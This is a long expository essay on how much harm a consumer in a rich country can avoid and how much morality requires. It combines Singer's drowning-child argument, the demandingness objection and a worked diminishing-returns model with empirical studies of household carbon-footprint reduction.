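# Diminishing returns in personal ethics: how much harm a consumer in a rich country can avoid, and how much morality requires

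## The question and the ideas it rests on

The ethics of consumption is the study, within moral philosophy, of what people owe to others, and to animals, when they buy things. In rich countries this covers most of daily life, because beef, petrol, cheap clothes and mobile phones are produced in ways that warm the climate, kill animals or exploit workers. The question is old. Lichtenberg (2010) recounts in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”* that in the early 1790s more than 300,000 people in England, out of 8 million, boycotted sugar to help end the slave trade. But sugar was a single product that a household could do without. A buyer who tried today to avoid every purchase with some harm behind it would soon have little time for anything else.

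A hypothetical shopper lives at the edge of a city in a rich country. She gave up beef in a week, and now cooks lentils, which she likes well enough, and spends less on food. Giving up her car would be very hard. Her job is forty minutes away by road but two hours away by bus, and her father lives in a village with no bus service, so without the car she would have to find other work or see much less of him. Her taxes pay for roads, hospitals and snowploughs, all of which burn fuel. She can't change that by shopping differently, and if she refused to pay her taxes, she would be taken to court and the same snowploughs would still run.

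How much of the harm tied to her life can she avoid, and how much must she avoid if she is not to act wrongly? The first question is mostly factual, and the answer depends on what cattle and engines emit, who sewed the shirt, and where the buses go. Facts alone won't answer the second, which is a moral question. Nobody would stop her from selling the car tomorrow, but that doesn't settle whether she does wrong by keeping it. The first answer goes far towards settling the second only with the taxes, since most philosophers accept that a person can have a duty to do only what she is able to do.

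### Harm, and duties not to harm and to help

On the usual account, you harm someone if you make him worse off than he would have been had you not acted as you did. If the driver had not run you over, your leg would not be broken. The account needs a baseline, a picture of how things would have gone otherwise. The baseline is obvious for a broken leg, but Lichtenberg points out that it gets lost in long and tangled histories. Nobody knows how people would be living now if there had been no colonialism, because nobody knows what would have happened in its place, and so it becomes unclear what "harm" means. The baseline for the shopper's driving is clearer, since one can say roughly how much less carbon dioxide would be in the air without it. It is harder to say who would be better off, and by how much.

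A negative duty is a duty not to harm people, and a positive duty is a duty to help them. Hardly anyone disputes that we have negative duties, but positive duties are controversial, and some philosophers reject them or think the law should not enforce them. The libertarian Robert Nozick held that the state may forbid people to harm one another but may not force them to help. Lichtenberg cites his example of a medical researcher who makes an important drug from materials anyone can get. Nozick thought the researcher has no responsibility to share the drug, because keeping it leaves nobody worse off than before. Most people find that too harsh and accept some duty to help, though they tend to think it is less strict than the duty not to harm and leaves the helper more freedom to decide when and how much to help.

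### Judging acts by their outcomes

Consequentialism is a family of views on which the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcome is. In the classic version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, an act is right if and only if the good it does for everyone, minus the bad, is greater than for any other act open to you at the time. "Everyone" includes all sentient beings, so the cow counts. The shopper's convenience counts too, but no more than the same amount of convenience for a stranger.

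Maximizing consequentialism is a strict view on which only the best act is right. Suppose your old shoes are dirty but still in good condition, and you would like a new pair for $100. If a charity could save a life with that money, it is wrong to buy the shoes. On this view, there is also no basic difference between causing a death and failing to prevent one, so the distinction between negative and positive duties has at most a practical use.

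Consequentialism also has looser versions, which Chappell (2020) defines alongside the strict one in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*. Satisficing consequentialism permits any act whose outcome is good enough. Scalar consequentialism has no requirements and only ranks acts as better or worse than one another. For example, it ranks giving $1,000 to charity as better than giving $100 and worse than giving $10,000.

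### Singer's principle and the drowning child

Much of the debate over how much morality requires goes back to *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), an essay that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made at least nine million people in East Bengal refugees. Singer proposed a principle in two versions, one stronger than the other.

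Under the strong version, we ought to prevent anything bad if we can do so without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance". Singer meant without causing something else as bad, doing something wrong in itself, or passing up some good of similar weight. The weak version (which he first called "moderate", then "weak" in a later postscript) applies only to very bad things, and only when we can prevent them without sacrificing anything morally significant.

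To illustrate the weak version, he described a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it. The man ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes are trivial next to a death.

Almost everybody agrees about the pond, but the principle is harder to accept because it takes no account of distance or of how many other people could help. A stranger ten thousand miles away has the same claim as a neighbour's child. Singer thinks the man would plainly be no less obliged to wade in if he saw other people standing around the pond doing nothing. He also considers a more careful version of the excuse that others could help: if everyone in my position gave £5, the refugees would have enough; I have no reason to give more than others in my position; so I need give only £5. Singer replies that this shows what I would owe *if* everyone gave £5. They don't, so a larger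 gift from me would prevent more suffering.

The two versions differ on when people may stop giving. Under the strong one, which Singer thought correct, people should give until one more gift would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave them living almost as the refugees did. The weak version may let them stop earlier. Even so, Singer expected that if people followed it, the consumer society would slow down and perhaps disappear, because it depends so much on spending he considered morally insignificant. In the postscript, he accepted John Arthur's objection that someone could sincerely consider fashionable dress morally significant and would then owe very little, so he came to think the weak principle too weak. Lichtenberg notes that Singer has since asked for much less in practice, hoping to persuade ordinary people.

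Both versions require the shopper to give up beef, provided that doing so prevents some serious harm. They may differ on the car. Time with her father is morally significant if anything is, so under the weak version she may keep the car. Under the strong version she may keep it only if that time matters as much as the harm her driving does, which it may not.

The pond case supports less than people sometimes think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, it would support the strong version only if the man had to lose something like both his legs to save the child, and few people are sure that he would be required to make that sacrifice. The same entry lists ways in which the pond differs from famine relief. The child is close by, the man can see whom he would save, and he alone can do it. Singer denies that such differences matter.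 In one test case against him, you come upon the pond while hurrying to make an urgent donation that will save two lives. If pulling out the child were just one way of doing good among others, you ought to keep going, but many people think you ought to stop. If they are right, rescuing someone in front of you is a separate and stronger duty, and it does not apply with full force to distant strangers. The people whom the shopper's exhaust will harm are distant strangers, and she will never know who they are.

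Lichtenberg changes the pond case so that the bystander pushed the child in. Almost anyone will say that he now has more reason to wade in, even if the push was an accident. That is good evidence that having done harm adds to a person's duty, but it doesn't show how much, because the reason to save a drowning child was already very strong.

Many philosophers take conclusions like Singer's as a sign that the theory behind them is wrong. The demandingness objection holds that a moral theory is mistaken if it requires too much of people. Philosophers usually raise it against maximizing consequentialism, which requires any sacrifice that benefits others even slightly more than it harms the person who makes it.

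### Acts beyond duty, and what duty costs

People ordinarily think that some acts are good to do but not wrong to leave undone. Philosophers call these acts supererogatory, from the Latin for paying out more than one owes. The idea is old in Catholic theology, but secular philosophers took it up only with J. O. Urmson's 1958 article "Saints and Heroes", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002). Philosophers before Urmson had sorted acts into the obligatory, the permitted and the forbidden. Urmson gave the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the people around him. Nobody could have blamed the soldier for not doing it, but calling the act merely "permitted" leaves out how good it was.

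Maximizing consequentialism has no category of acts beyond duty, since any act short of the best is wrong. *The Demandingness Objection*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, gives the example of eating out. The money a person spends on it could buy several bednets, each of which would protect two children from malaria for about two years, so on the strict view the diner seems to have acted wrongly. Singer reached a similar conclusion about clothes without relying on the whole of that theory. He argued that when people buy new clothes only to look well dressed, they ought to have given the money to famine relief, and that giving it would not have been generous. He allowed that some acts might still lie beyond duty, but thought his society had drawn the line in the wrong place.

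If selling the car is supererogatory, the shopper deserves credit for selling it and no blame for keeping it. But if she has a duty to sell it, she does wrong each time she drives to work. Choosing the lentils is less likely to earn her this kind of credit. Philosophers disagree about whether a supererogatory act must involve a sacrifice, but when an act requires almost no sacrifice, it is hard to see what would excuse her from doing it.

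The burden, or "cost", of a moral requirement is whatever a person loses or endures by complying with it. Most writers have measured it only in lost well-being. McElwee (2022), in *Cost and psychological difficulty*, argues that it also includes psychological difficulty, meaning the willpower or mental effort an act takes, and that the importance of this difficulty does not reduce to that of lost well-being. The two often occur together, but not always. A man who grew up on steak might fight the craving every evening for months while his health, finances and general contentment stay the same. A commuter who sells her car could struggle with the decision for only an afternoon, then lose more than two and a half hours every working day for as long as she keeps the job. Both difficulty and lost well-being count as burden, so a view that includes only one of them will misjudge the burden on either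 the steak-eater or the commuter.

### Why purchases are a hard case

The shopper's choices seem to fall under the negative duty, because she is being asked only to stop adding to some damage, not to rescue anyone. Negative duties are often thought to be easy to keep, since most people get through the day without killing or robbing anyone and don't have to try.

Lichtenberg lists the instructions that a conscientious person now hears about avoiding harm as a consumer: turn down the thermostat, drive less, don't fly unless you really need to, don't buy clothes from sweatshops (and find out which those are), ask whether eight-year-olds knotted the rug. Nearly all of these amount to a "don't", but her central argument is that together they can demand as much of a person as helping others does. This brings two common convictions into conflict. One is that people must not harm others, even when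 it would suit them very well to do so. The other is that morality leaves people a fair amount of room to live as they like.

The question is harder still because some harms, such as climate change, are aggregative, meaning that they arise only from many people's acts together. A punch on the nose does visible damage by itself, but no single commute is enough to injure anyone, and burning a litre of petrol would be innocent if few others did it. Sweatshops are different because each act of exploitation is wrong in itself, whatever anyone else does, although the buyer is far removed from it. The political theorist Kahn (2023) observes that people cause aggregative harms and can foresee them, but that it is still unclear what duties these harms create.

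## What diminishing returns to moral effort are, and when they hold

Whatever duty the shopper has to avoid these harms, the first steps are much easier than the later ones. Eating lentils requires almost no sacrifice, while selling her car would require a great deal. People often sum this up by saying that moral effort has diminishing returns. Economists gave that phrase a fairly exact meaning, and in that sense it is true of only some kinds of effort.

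A person who takes on e units of burden in a year averts a total harm of B(e). Her marginal return is the harm averted by the next unit of burden, B(e + 1) − B(e). Returns diminish wherever the marginal return shrinks as e grows, so that B keeps rising but more and more slowly. For example, if her first ten units of burden avert 300 units of harm and the next ten avert only 40, the second ten still raise the total to 340.

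Economists worked the idea out for farming. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Marshall described labour and capital as going into a field in equal "doses", and considered a farmer deciding whether to have the field hoed once more. The return to that dose is the part of the crop that would not have grown without the extra hoeing. By the "last" dose, Marshall meant the one the farmer was only just willing to pay for. It need not come last in time, since the farmer still has to bring in the harvest. Likewise, the shopper's marginal effort is the one she is undecided about making, whenever in the year it falls.

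### A household with 1,700 units of harm

Suppose a household's shopping, travel and taxes are linked to 1,700 units of harm a year, and that a unit of burden is as bad as a unit of harm, so the two can be added together. Nobody can weigh a missed visit to a parent against a tonne of carbon dioxide this precisely, but anyone who calls a sacrifice "not worth it" is making some comparison of this kind. The household has five options, and it must take each one in full or not at all.

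| Option | Harm averted | Burden | Harm averted per unit of burden | Harm left | Harm left plus burden so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| A: stop eating beef | 300 | 10 | 30 | 1,400 | 1,410 |
| B: drop one long flight | 250 | 20 | 12.5 | 1,150 | 1,180 |
| C: keep phones longer | 50 | 5 | 10 | 1,100 | 1,135 |
| D: give up a suburban car | 400 | 100 | 4 | 700 | 835 |
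| E: trace every ingredient and supplier | 20 | 80 | 0.25 | 680 | 895 |

Options A to C cut the harm by 35 percent and add 35 units of burden. Giving up the car cuts it by almost 24 more percentage points but adds 100 units of burden. Tracing every ingredient and supplier adds 80 units of burden and cuts the harm by about one point. After that, 680 units of harm remain, from things such as the roads and snowploughs that the household's taxes pay for. This is the household's floor, the harm linked to a person's life that no choice open to that person can remove.

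These numbers are imaginary. Researchers can measure a real household's carbon emissions, but the burdens are much harder to pin down.

### Where a maximizer stops

A maximizing consequentialist wants the last column as low as possible, because the household's own losses count as much as anyone else's. The sum falls to 835 once the household gives up its car, then rises to 895 if it starts tracing ingredients. The theory therefore requires A to D and rejects E, which adds 80 to the household's losses and spares others only 20. On the strict version, E is wrong, however conscientious it looks, because it leaves the world 60 units worse off.

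If burden increased smoothly, the maximizer would stop when the marginal return had fallen to one. This is the "level of marginal utility" at which a donor may stop under Singer's strong principle. The household reaches this point after 135 units of burden, when it still has its home and most of its pleasures. A shopper soon runs out of harmful purchases that are easy to give up, while a donor can keep finding people to help until she is nearly as poor as they are.

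Some people go further and want clean hands, meaning no part in any harm that they could have avoided. The household could avoid the last 20 units of harm, so keeping clean hands requires E as well, which brings the burden to 215. That is 80 units more than under maximizing consequentialism, the theory that philosophers most often criticize as too demanding. A defender might reply that harm to others should count for more than inconvenience to oneself. That would justify E only if a unit of harm counted for more than four units of burden, and even then, someone who insists on clean hands could have to take some still more fiddly precaution that was not worth taking.

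The verdict on the car would also reverse if the household's burden counted for more than four times as much as harm to others, and some of the rules that philosophers have proposed for limiting obligation give the agent's burden extra weight. Without this extra weight, the maximizer's stopping point can seem harsh. If a further option burdened the household by 100 units and averted 101 units of harm to others, the household would have to take it. Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, cites a complaint of this kind from the philosopher Douglas Portmore, who finds it incredible that people should have to sacrifice even their own lives for the smallest possible net gain.

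### Why the curve bends

The household's returns diminish partly because the table lists the best options first. If the household started from the bottom, its returns would increase throughout, with the first 80 units of burden averting 20 units of harm, the next 100 averting 400, and the last 35 averting 600. Any set of options that don't affect one another will show diminishing returns when taken in order from most to least harm averted per unit of burden, and increasing returns when taken in reverse.

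Climate economists draw a similar curve the other way up, called a marginal abatement cost curve, which shows the cost of avoiding each further tonne of emissions. According to *Technology and learning in a global MAC curve* (2015), the unit cost typically starts low and rises as the total cut approaches 100 percent. Part of this rise comes from how analysts build the curve. Glenk, Meier and Reichelstein (2025) explain in *Constructing Carbon Abatement Cost Curves* that the classical version always rises because analysts sort the measures from cheapest to most expensive.

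A person benefits from the sorting only if she roughly knows the order and follows it. If she spent her first conscientious year reading labels and gave up beef in her second, her efforts would become more productive. This may be quite common, since people see labels every day and book a long flight perhaps once a year. David Ricardo mistakenly assumed that people follow such an order with land, writing that settlers in a new country always farm the richest soil first. Marshall corrected him, noting that settlers choose land they can plough at once with the tools they have, and pass over waterlogged ground that would be richer after some work.

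Returns can also fall within a single option. Cannan (1892), in *The Origin of the Law of Diminishing Returns, 1813-15*, quotes a pamphlet by Edward West, who gave two reasons why extra farm work brings in less and less: farmers have to move on to poorer land, and good land itself yields less to each additional worker. West argued for the second reason by pointing out that if the best land repaid the hundredth labourer as well as the tenth, nobody would farm the bad land. Beef is probably similar. People first give up the beef dinners they care least about, so skipping each further dinner is a greater burden but avoids about the same harm. The table doesn't show this because it lists beef as a single choice.

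A third cause of diminishing returns is that giving can become more burdensome as people give more. Weber imagines a donor who can save one life for every €50, so €1,000 saves 20 lives and €1,050 saves 21. Her return per euro stays constant. But money matters more to people the less of it they have, so giving up the twenty-first €50 reduces her well-being more than giving up the first, and her return per unit of burden falls. Weber thinks the same holds for most things people can give, including time. He is less sure about willpower. The twenty-first hour of hard work may take more willpower than the first, but if it takes the same amount, he sees no reason to treat the two hours differently.

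Whatever order the household makes its changes in, returns must eventually diminish in one limited sense. The household can avert at most 1,020 units of harm by changing how it lives, so if it took on more than 1,020 units of burden, its average return would have to be below one. This limit doesn't determine where returns begin to diminish. Brue (1993), in *Retrospectives*, found that even the economists who developed the law of diminishing returns defined it loosely, offered weak proofs, and rarely tested it against evidence.

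### Start-up costs, thresholds and habits

Some efforts achieve almost nothing at first. The eighteenth-century French economist Turgot, in a passage translated by Cannan, compared soil to a stiff spring loaded with equal weights. The first weight hardly moves it, the next ones bend it a good deal, and later ones bend it less and less. Turgot wrote that seed thrown on unploughed ground is nearly all wasted, but that ploughing two or three times might multiply the crop by four or even ten. Marshall's example was a marsh, which has to be drained only once. The first work on it earns little, the return rises as the drainage progresses, and afterwards it may fall again.

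A household that moves so it can live without a car takes on months of burden (viewings, packing, a new school) before it averts any harm. The benefit comes all at once when it gives up the car. The simple rule of stopping when the next unit of burden averts less than one unit of harm fails here, because a household that followed it would never start the move. The rule works only where returns fall steadily. Otherwise a maximizer has to compare whole plans.

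The car involves a threshold too. Driving half as far saves about half the petrol, but it avoids the harm of building a car only if the household eventually drives so little that it can do without one.

Habits can make later effort less burdensome. Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Form a Habit*, reviewed 20 studies of people taking up healthy behaviours such as flossing, stretching or eating better. Repeating an act in the same setting gradually makes it automatic. In two of the studies, the median times for this were 59 and 66 days, though individuals took from 4 to 335 days. If giving up beef works the same way, its 10 units of burden apply only to the first year, and the burden in the second year might be only 2.

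This evidence is weak. Only four of the 20 studies reported how long habits took to form, and eleven had a high risk of bias. In the study with the 59-day median, just 23 percent of participants formed the habit. The reviewers also left out studies of people trying to stop doing something unhealthy, so the findings may not apply to giving up beef.

Becker, Kozmér and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between meat disgust and meat avoidance*, come closer to the household's case. They surveyed 40 meat eaters before and after a January in which they tried to eat no meat. Those who cut down more tended to find meat more disgusting afterwards, and a person who finds steak disgusting needs no willpower to refuse it. But only 11 of the 40 went the whole month without meat. They had also all chosen to take part, so something else about the keener participants may explain both why they ate less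 meat and why they came to find it more disgusting. An older survey of 104 vegetarians, which Becker and colleagues cite, fits the same pattern. In that survey, 53 percent said they avoided meat because it disgusted them, but only about 14 percent said disgust had been among their reasons for starting. If later years really are easier, a person who goes back to eating meat in February has been through the hardest part and avoided very little harm.

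### Choosing with a limited budget of effort

Suppose now that the household can take on at most 115 units of burden. It might go down the table, taking the best ratio first. Beef, the flight and the phones use up 35 units. The car needs 100, more than the 80 that remain, so the household uses those on tracing ingredients. That averts 620 units of harm.

It could have done much better with beef, the phones and the car, which also come to exactly 115 units of burden and together avert 750. This is the best possible set, even though dropping the flight averts about three times as much harm per unit of burden as giving up the car. The flight is left out because it would use up 20 units needed for giving up the car. The phones have a worse ratio than the flight, but their burden is small enough to fit alongside beef and the car.

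The best choice changes in odd ways as the limit rises:

| Most burden the household can take | Best set | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | A, B, C | 600 |
| 110 | A, D | 700 |
| 115 | A, C, D | 750 |
| 130 | A, B, D | 950 |
| 135 | A, B, C, D | 1,000 |

A household that went from 35 units to 110 ought to start flying again, although a neighbour who noticed only the flights would think it had stopped caring.

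Glenk and colleagues prove that this can happen with just two measures, if the one with the lower unit cost also makes the smaller cut. As the target gets stricter, a firm adopts the small measure, then replaces it with the large one, and finally adopts both. They also studied cement plants, which have nine possible measures and 512 combinations of them. Only 18 combinations are efficient, meaning that no other combination cuts emissions further without costing more, and only nine of the 18 are ever the best response to a carbon price. The household has 32 combinations, of which 11 are efficient, counting doing nothing, and six are ever best for someone who takes every option worth its burden at some fixed rate of exchange.

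The budget puzzle doesn't arise for that person, or for the maximizing consequentialist, who takes A to D. It arises for people who think there is a limit to the total sacrifice morality can require. They can't just tell the household to start with whatever does the most good for the least trouble and stop at the limit.

Health services have the same difficulty. They can fund every treatment that is worth its price, or fix a budget and buy as much health as possible with it. Epstein, Chalabi and colleagues (2005) note in *Mathematical programming for the optimal allocation of health care resources* that the standard versions of both rules assume that returns are constant, that treatments don't affect one another, and that a treatment can be given to any fraction of the patients. The last assumption fails for the household, which can't give up part of a car. If it could give up four-fifths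 of one, it could also choose A, B and C and avert 920 units within its budget of 115.

All-or-nothing choices matter more when they are larger. In a worked example from the British health service, Epstein and colleagues required all patients with type 1 diabetes, a large group, to get the same treatment. This lost 520 quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length of life with health, compared with 19 when they applied the same requirement to a small group of lymphoma patients. Likewise, it matters a lot that the household's car is all or nothing, but hardly at all that its phones are.

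Options can also interfere with each other. A household that has given up beef has fewer bad ingredients to trace. In the cement study, a plant that expects a constant carbon price of €24 a tonne does best to adopt four measures at once and cut its emissions by about a third. If it expects the price to jump to €187 after 15 years, it should start with only two of them and cut by about 9 percent, because one of the others would block a better combination later. Sometimes the expensive measure should come first. Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017), in *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, argue that a long-term plan to cut emissions should begin with substantial investment. If the household's car breaks down this month, it should consider the car before beef, because a new car may tie it to driving for ten years, while it can give up beef at any time.

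### Better uses of effort, and the floor

People who say that ethical shopping has diminishing returns sometimes mean that the effort would do more good elsewhere, which is a separate claim. Marshall observed that when land is free, a farmer who acquires more labour takes on another acre instead of working the old one harder, because the new acre will yield more, even though extra work on the old one would still have yielded something. In the same way, the household might do more good by giving money away than by giving up its car, and this could be true even if the returns to careful shopping never fell. Falling returns to shopping also don't show that moral effort in general has falling returns, since Weber's donor still saves a life with every €50. And a better use of effort replaces giving up the car only if the two compete for the same time, money or willpower. If the household can manage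 both, and each averts more harm than the burden it adds, a maximizer will require both.

Diminishing returns are also distinct from a floor, which is the harm that the household cannot remove. Returns could stay level, at five units of harm for every unit of burden, until 680 units were left, and then drop to nothing. They could also diminish forever without the harm reaching a floor. Harm that is hard to remove is easily mistaken for harm that nobody can remove. Glenk and colleagues estimate that European cement makers would keep emitting at least 4 percent of their current emissions unless the carbon price reached several hundred euros a tonne. That remainder depends on the price, and the researchers separately define the lowest level that a plant could reach by any available means. The household's last 20 avoidable units are like the cement makers' 4 percent. The household needs a reason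 to leave them alone, and it has a good one, because removing them would do more harm than good. It needs no such reason for the 680 units that it cannot remove.

Both the curve and the floor depend on time and place. Cannan complained that West, Malthus and Ricardo had drawn a general law from a few years of wartime farming, when over the longer run farming methods had improved and an ever smaller share of the population had been able to feed everyone else. The options open to a household can improve too. A new bus line might cut the burden of living without a car from 100 units to 30, and electric snowploughs would lower the floor.

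## How far households can cut their carbon emissions

The household's 1,700 units of harm are imaginary, but researchers have estimated one kind of harm, greenhouse gas emissions, for real households. A person's carbon footprint is the total emissions caused by everything they use, including emissions from making their phone in a factory on another continent. Researchers convert each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. All figures below are in tonnes of this carbon dioxide equivalent per year.

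People may not cut a given tonne of carbon from their footprint because they are unwilling to, because it would be a heavy burden, or because they have no way to do so. These cases look alike from outside, and people often say "I can't" when they mean that they would hate to. But impossibility excuses a person from making the cut, mere unwillingness doesn't, and philosophers disagree about whether a heavy burden does.

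### What 308 households chose

The fullest evidence on households' willingness to cut emissions comes from a European project called HOPE (Household Preferences for Reducing Greenhouse Gas Emissions). *Household Preferences to Reduce Their Greenhouse Gas Footprint* (Sköld, Baltruszewicz and colleagues, 2018) reports its results for 308 households in Bergen, Umeå, Mannheim and the area around Aix-en-Provence. In 2016 each household spent about two hours filling in a questionnaire on its heating, travel, food and other spending, and the researchers calculated its footprint from the answers. The median was 9.5 tonnes per "consumption unit", which counts the first adult in a household as one, each further adult as a half and each child under 15 as 0.3. Travel made up 34 percent of the footprint, food 30 percent and housing 21 percent.

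One member of the household then looked through up to 65 cards. Each card proposed a change, such as driving 30 percent less, and showed how much carbon it would save that household, how it would affect the budget, and whether it would affect anyone's health. In the first round, the researchers asked which changes the person would like to make to halve the footprint by 2030. People whose choices fell short said in a second round what they would choose if forced to reach the target.

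In the voluntary round, the median footprint fell by 25 percent, from 9.5 tonnes to 7.1. By the end of the forced round, the median cut was 48 percent. Most households reached the target or came very close. The few that didn't had started with small footprints and ran out of cards.

People tended to volunteer for the changes that saved least. The two most popular were buying products with less or greener packaging (chosen by 65 percent) and recycling 30 percent more (63 percent), which together would save a typical household about 0.2 tonnes. The 20 most popular changes together would save about 2 tonnes. Three unpopular changes would save about 4.6 tonnes, nearly half the median footprint: giving up the car, cutting flights within Europe by 90 percent, and cutting flights between continents by 90 percent.

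Households were far less willing to make large changes than small ones. Of the households that could choose each card, 38 percent would eat 30 percent more vegetarian food, but only 4 percent would become vegetarian. Likewise, 34 percent would buy a greener car, but only 4 percent would give up their car. HOPE's *Which mitigation actions are households willing to implement?* reports that of the 128 households that had flown between continents, ten volunteered to cut such flights by 90 percent. After the researchers pressed households to cut more, 17 percent had become vegetarian on paper, 21 percent had given up their car, and about half had cut their flights by 90 percent.

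This looks like diminishing returns but doesn't quite prove them. Returns diminish only if the burden per tonne rises, and a large change is usually a larger burden simply because it is large. Giving up a car might be ten times as burdensome as looking for greener packaging and still be less of a burden per tonne, because it saves far more than ten times as much carbon. The percentages also count people rather than measure burdens, so they don't show that becoming vegetarian is nine times as hard as eating somewhat less meat. Of the two pairs, the vegetarian one is better evidence, since it compares a smaller and a larger change of the same kind. Even there, Sköld and colleagues point out that the wording may have mattered. "Become a vegetarian" sounds like a change of identity, and more people might have agreed to "switch to a plant-based diet".

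The order of the changes matters too. The real households began with packaging rather than the most effective changes, so their savings per change would have risen if they had continued, and any that stopped early would have missed the largest savings.

Their footprints also suggest a correction to how the table treats beef. Red meat accounted for 11 percent of emissions from food, or about 3 percent of the whole footprint, although restaurant meals would add a little more. The invented household averts 300 of its 1,700 units, about 18 percent, by giving up beef. Carbon alone can't account for that much, so most of the 300 units must represent other harm, such as the harm to the cattle.

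The forced round is weaker evidence of what people would do, because nobody had to live with the result. Some participants may have picked cards just to reach 50 percent and finish the exercise. But the round shows that most households had enough changes available to reach that target. They therefore stopped at 25 percent in the voluntary round mostly because they were unwilling to make further changes or found them too burdensome, and only rarely because further cuts were impossible.

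### Why they refused

Cost explains little of households' unwillingness to consume less. In HOPE's *What are the reasons behind households’ preferences for reducing greenhouse gas emissions?*, participants rated their willingness to make each change from 1 to 5. On average, they were willing to do the same things more efficiently or substitute one thing for another, but unwilling to cut down or give anything up. Yet the efficient options tended to cost money, while giving things up saved up to about €160 a month per consumption unit, so people choosing on price would have made the opposite choices.

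The interviews suggest why people found the changes burdensome. People talked about visiting friends and relatives, looking after family, seeing other cultures, and the time it takes to live in a climate-friendly way. Many found public transport too slow or said it couldn't get them where they had to go. The shopper whose father lives in a village is in a similar position. For people like her, selling the car would save money but reduce their well-being, and their refusal reflects that loss.

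Other reasons had less to do with burden. One interviewee said that a semester abroad looks better on a CV than staying home to protect the air. Another would put the climate first "only if everyone helps". The second could bear the sacrifice but objected to making it alone. That complaint is about fairness, and it resembles the excuse Singer discussed in his example of the £5 donors.

Some participants who seemed to refuse a measure were actually unable to take it. More than a third of the participants rented their homes, and a tenant usually can't replace the boiler or insulate the roof, though the landlord can. So even when people can't cut part of their own footprint, someone else may be able to.

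### What programmes achieve

The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, has estimated that programmes to persuade people to change their behaviour achieve roughly a tenth of the possible emissions saving. Its 2025 working paper, *The Effective Impact of Behavioral Shifts in Energy, Transport, and Food*, combines estimates of what each change could save with trials of programmes that covered more than 1.3 million people. Eleven changes, including living without a car, flying less, installing solar panels and eating less meat, could together save about 6.53 tonnes per person. The programmes achieved about 0.63 tonnes.

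The 0.63 tonnes is an average that includes people who changed nothing. The typical programme raised the share of people who made a change by about ten percentage points, compared with a group outside the programme. Suppose a campaign persuades ten drivers in a hundred to give up their cars, and each car emits two tonnes. The average saving across the hundred is 0.2 tonnes, but each of the ten saves two tonnes. A city can use such an average to estimate roughly what a campaign would achieve, but it is almost no use for predicting how much the shopper would cut her emissions by selling her car.

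WRI's own article for the general public is unclear about this, because it describes the 0.63 tonnes as what people typically save when they attempt the changes. A reader could conclude that even a determined person who does everything right gets only a tenth of the benefit.

We also can't tell from the figure why the other ninety kept driving. Some may have had no bus, and others may have deleted the email. Most of the programmes were also quite gentle. According to WRI's 2026 follow-up, *Calculating the Biggest Climate Behavior Change Wins Doesn't Start with Individuals*, giving people information changes the behaviour of about 6 in 100, while changing how the options are laid out changes the behaviour of about 14. The trials of financial incentives mostly offered small sums, so larger ones might well work better.

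The same article gives a reason to be cautious about inferring from people's refusal of a change that it would be a burden to them. In 2022 New York City's public hospitals made plant-based meals the default for inpatients, who can still ask for meat. Emissions from the hospitals' food have fallen by 36 percent, and patient satisfaction stands at 98 percent. People who would have turned down a card about vegetarian food may have eaten the Moroccan vegetable tagine without complaint. This suggests that people sometimes refuse a change they would hardly mind in practice, though it doesn't show that vegetarianism is easy, since a hospital stay is much shorter than a lasting change of diet.

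WRI also points out that 6.53 tonnes is more than the 6.28 tonnes the average person in the world emits. This doesn't mean that anyone could cut their footprint to zero, because the large savings come from people who drive and fly a lot, and the average includes billions who do neither. The average is also the world's total emissions divided by its population, so it includes emissions from armies and road-building, which going vegan doesn't reduce.

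### The most that new habits could save

*Unlocking global carbon reduction potential by embracing low-carbon lifestyles* (Guan, Shan and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of spending and trade in 116 countries to estimate what household changes could achieve, regardless of whether people are willing to make them. It calculates what would happen if everyone with a carbon footprint above 4.6 tonnes adopted a combination of 21 changes in diet, travel, housing, clothing and leisure. That threshold is the most that an average person could emit in 2020 on a path that keeps warming below two degrees, and 23.7 percent of people were above it.

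Household emissions in the 116 countries would fall by 40.1 percent. In North America, they would fall by two thirds, from an average of 17.2 tonnes per person to about 5.7 tonnes, which is still above the researchers' limit of 4.6 tonnes.

Guan and colleagues call this an estimate of the maximum achievable saving, and they don't claim that anyone would agree to it. Some of the changes would be a heavy burden. The largest single saving, 10.9 percent, comes from using fewer commercial services, which for well-off people mostly means giving up leisure activities. A person could also exceed the estimate by making changes that are not among the 21 listed.

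The model also accounts for the rebound effect, which the HOPE researchers left out. This effect occurs when people save money by giving something up and spend it on something else that causes emissions, as they often do. If the shopper saves money by cooking lentils instead of beef and puts it towards a flight to Lisbon, she may cause more emissions than before. Guan and colleagues estimate that people would lose 45.8 percent of the carbon savings if they spent the money as they usually do, and 6.5 percent if they spent all of it on the least polluting things available. The 40 percent cut would then shrink to between 22 and 37 percent.

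The rebound effect probably matters more for HOPE's forced round than for its voluntary one. The voluntary choices barely changed household budgets, but halving the footprint saved money, and the 48 percent cut was in effect calculated as if nobody spent those savings.

### The part that no purchase can reach

Gutowski, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his students had already allowed for the rebound in a study of how Americans live (Gutowski 2008). They counted all of a person's spending, including whatever the person bought with money saved on petrol. Their suggestions for spending such savings harmlessly included psychoanalysis, legal services and a personal trainer. The class examined 18 ways of life, including those of a homeless person, two Buddhist monks, a retired person, an investment banker and a US senator. The students interviewed many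 of these people and estimated figures for the rest, then used a model of the American economy to calculate the energy use and emissions from their spending.

According to MIT News' *Leaving our mark*, even the most frugal Americans studied had large carbon footprints. The smallest, 8.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, belonged to a homeless person who ate in soup kitchens and slept in shelters. The American average was 20 tonnes and the world average was four. Nobody in the study used less than 120 gigajoules of energy a year, nearly double the world average.

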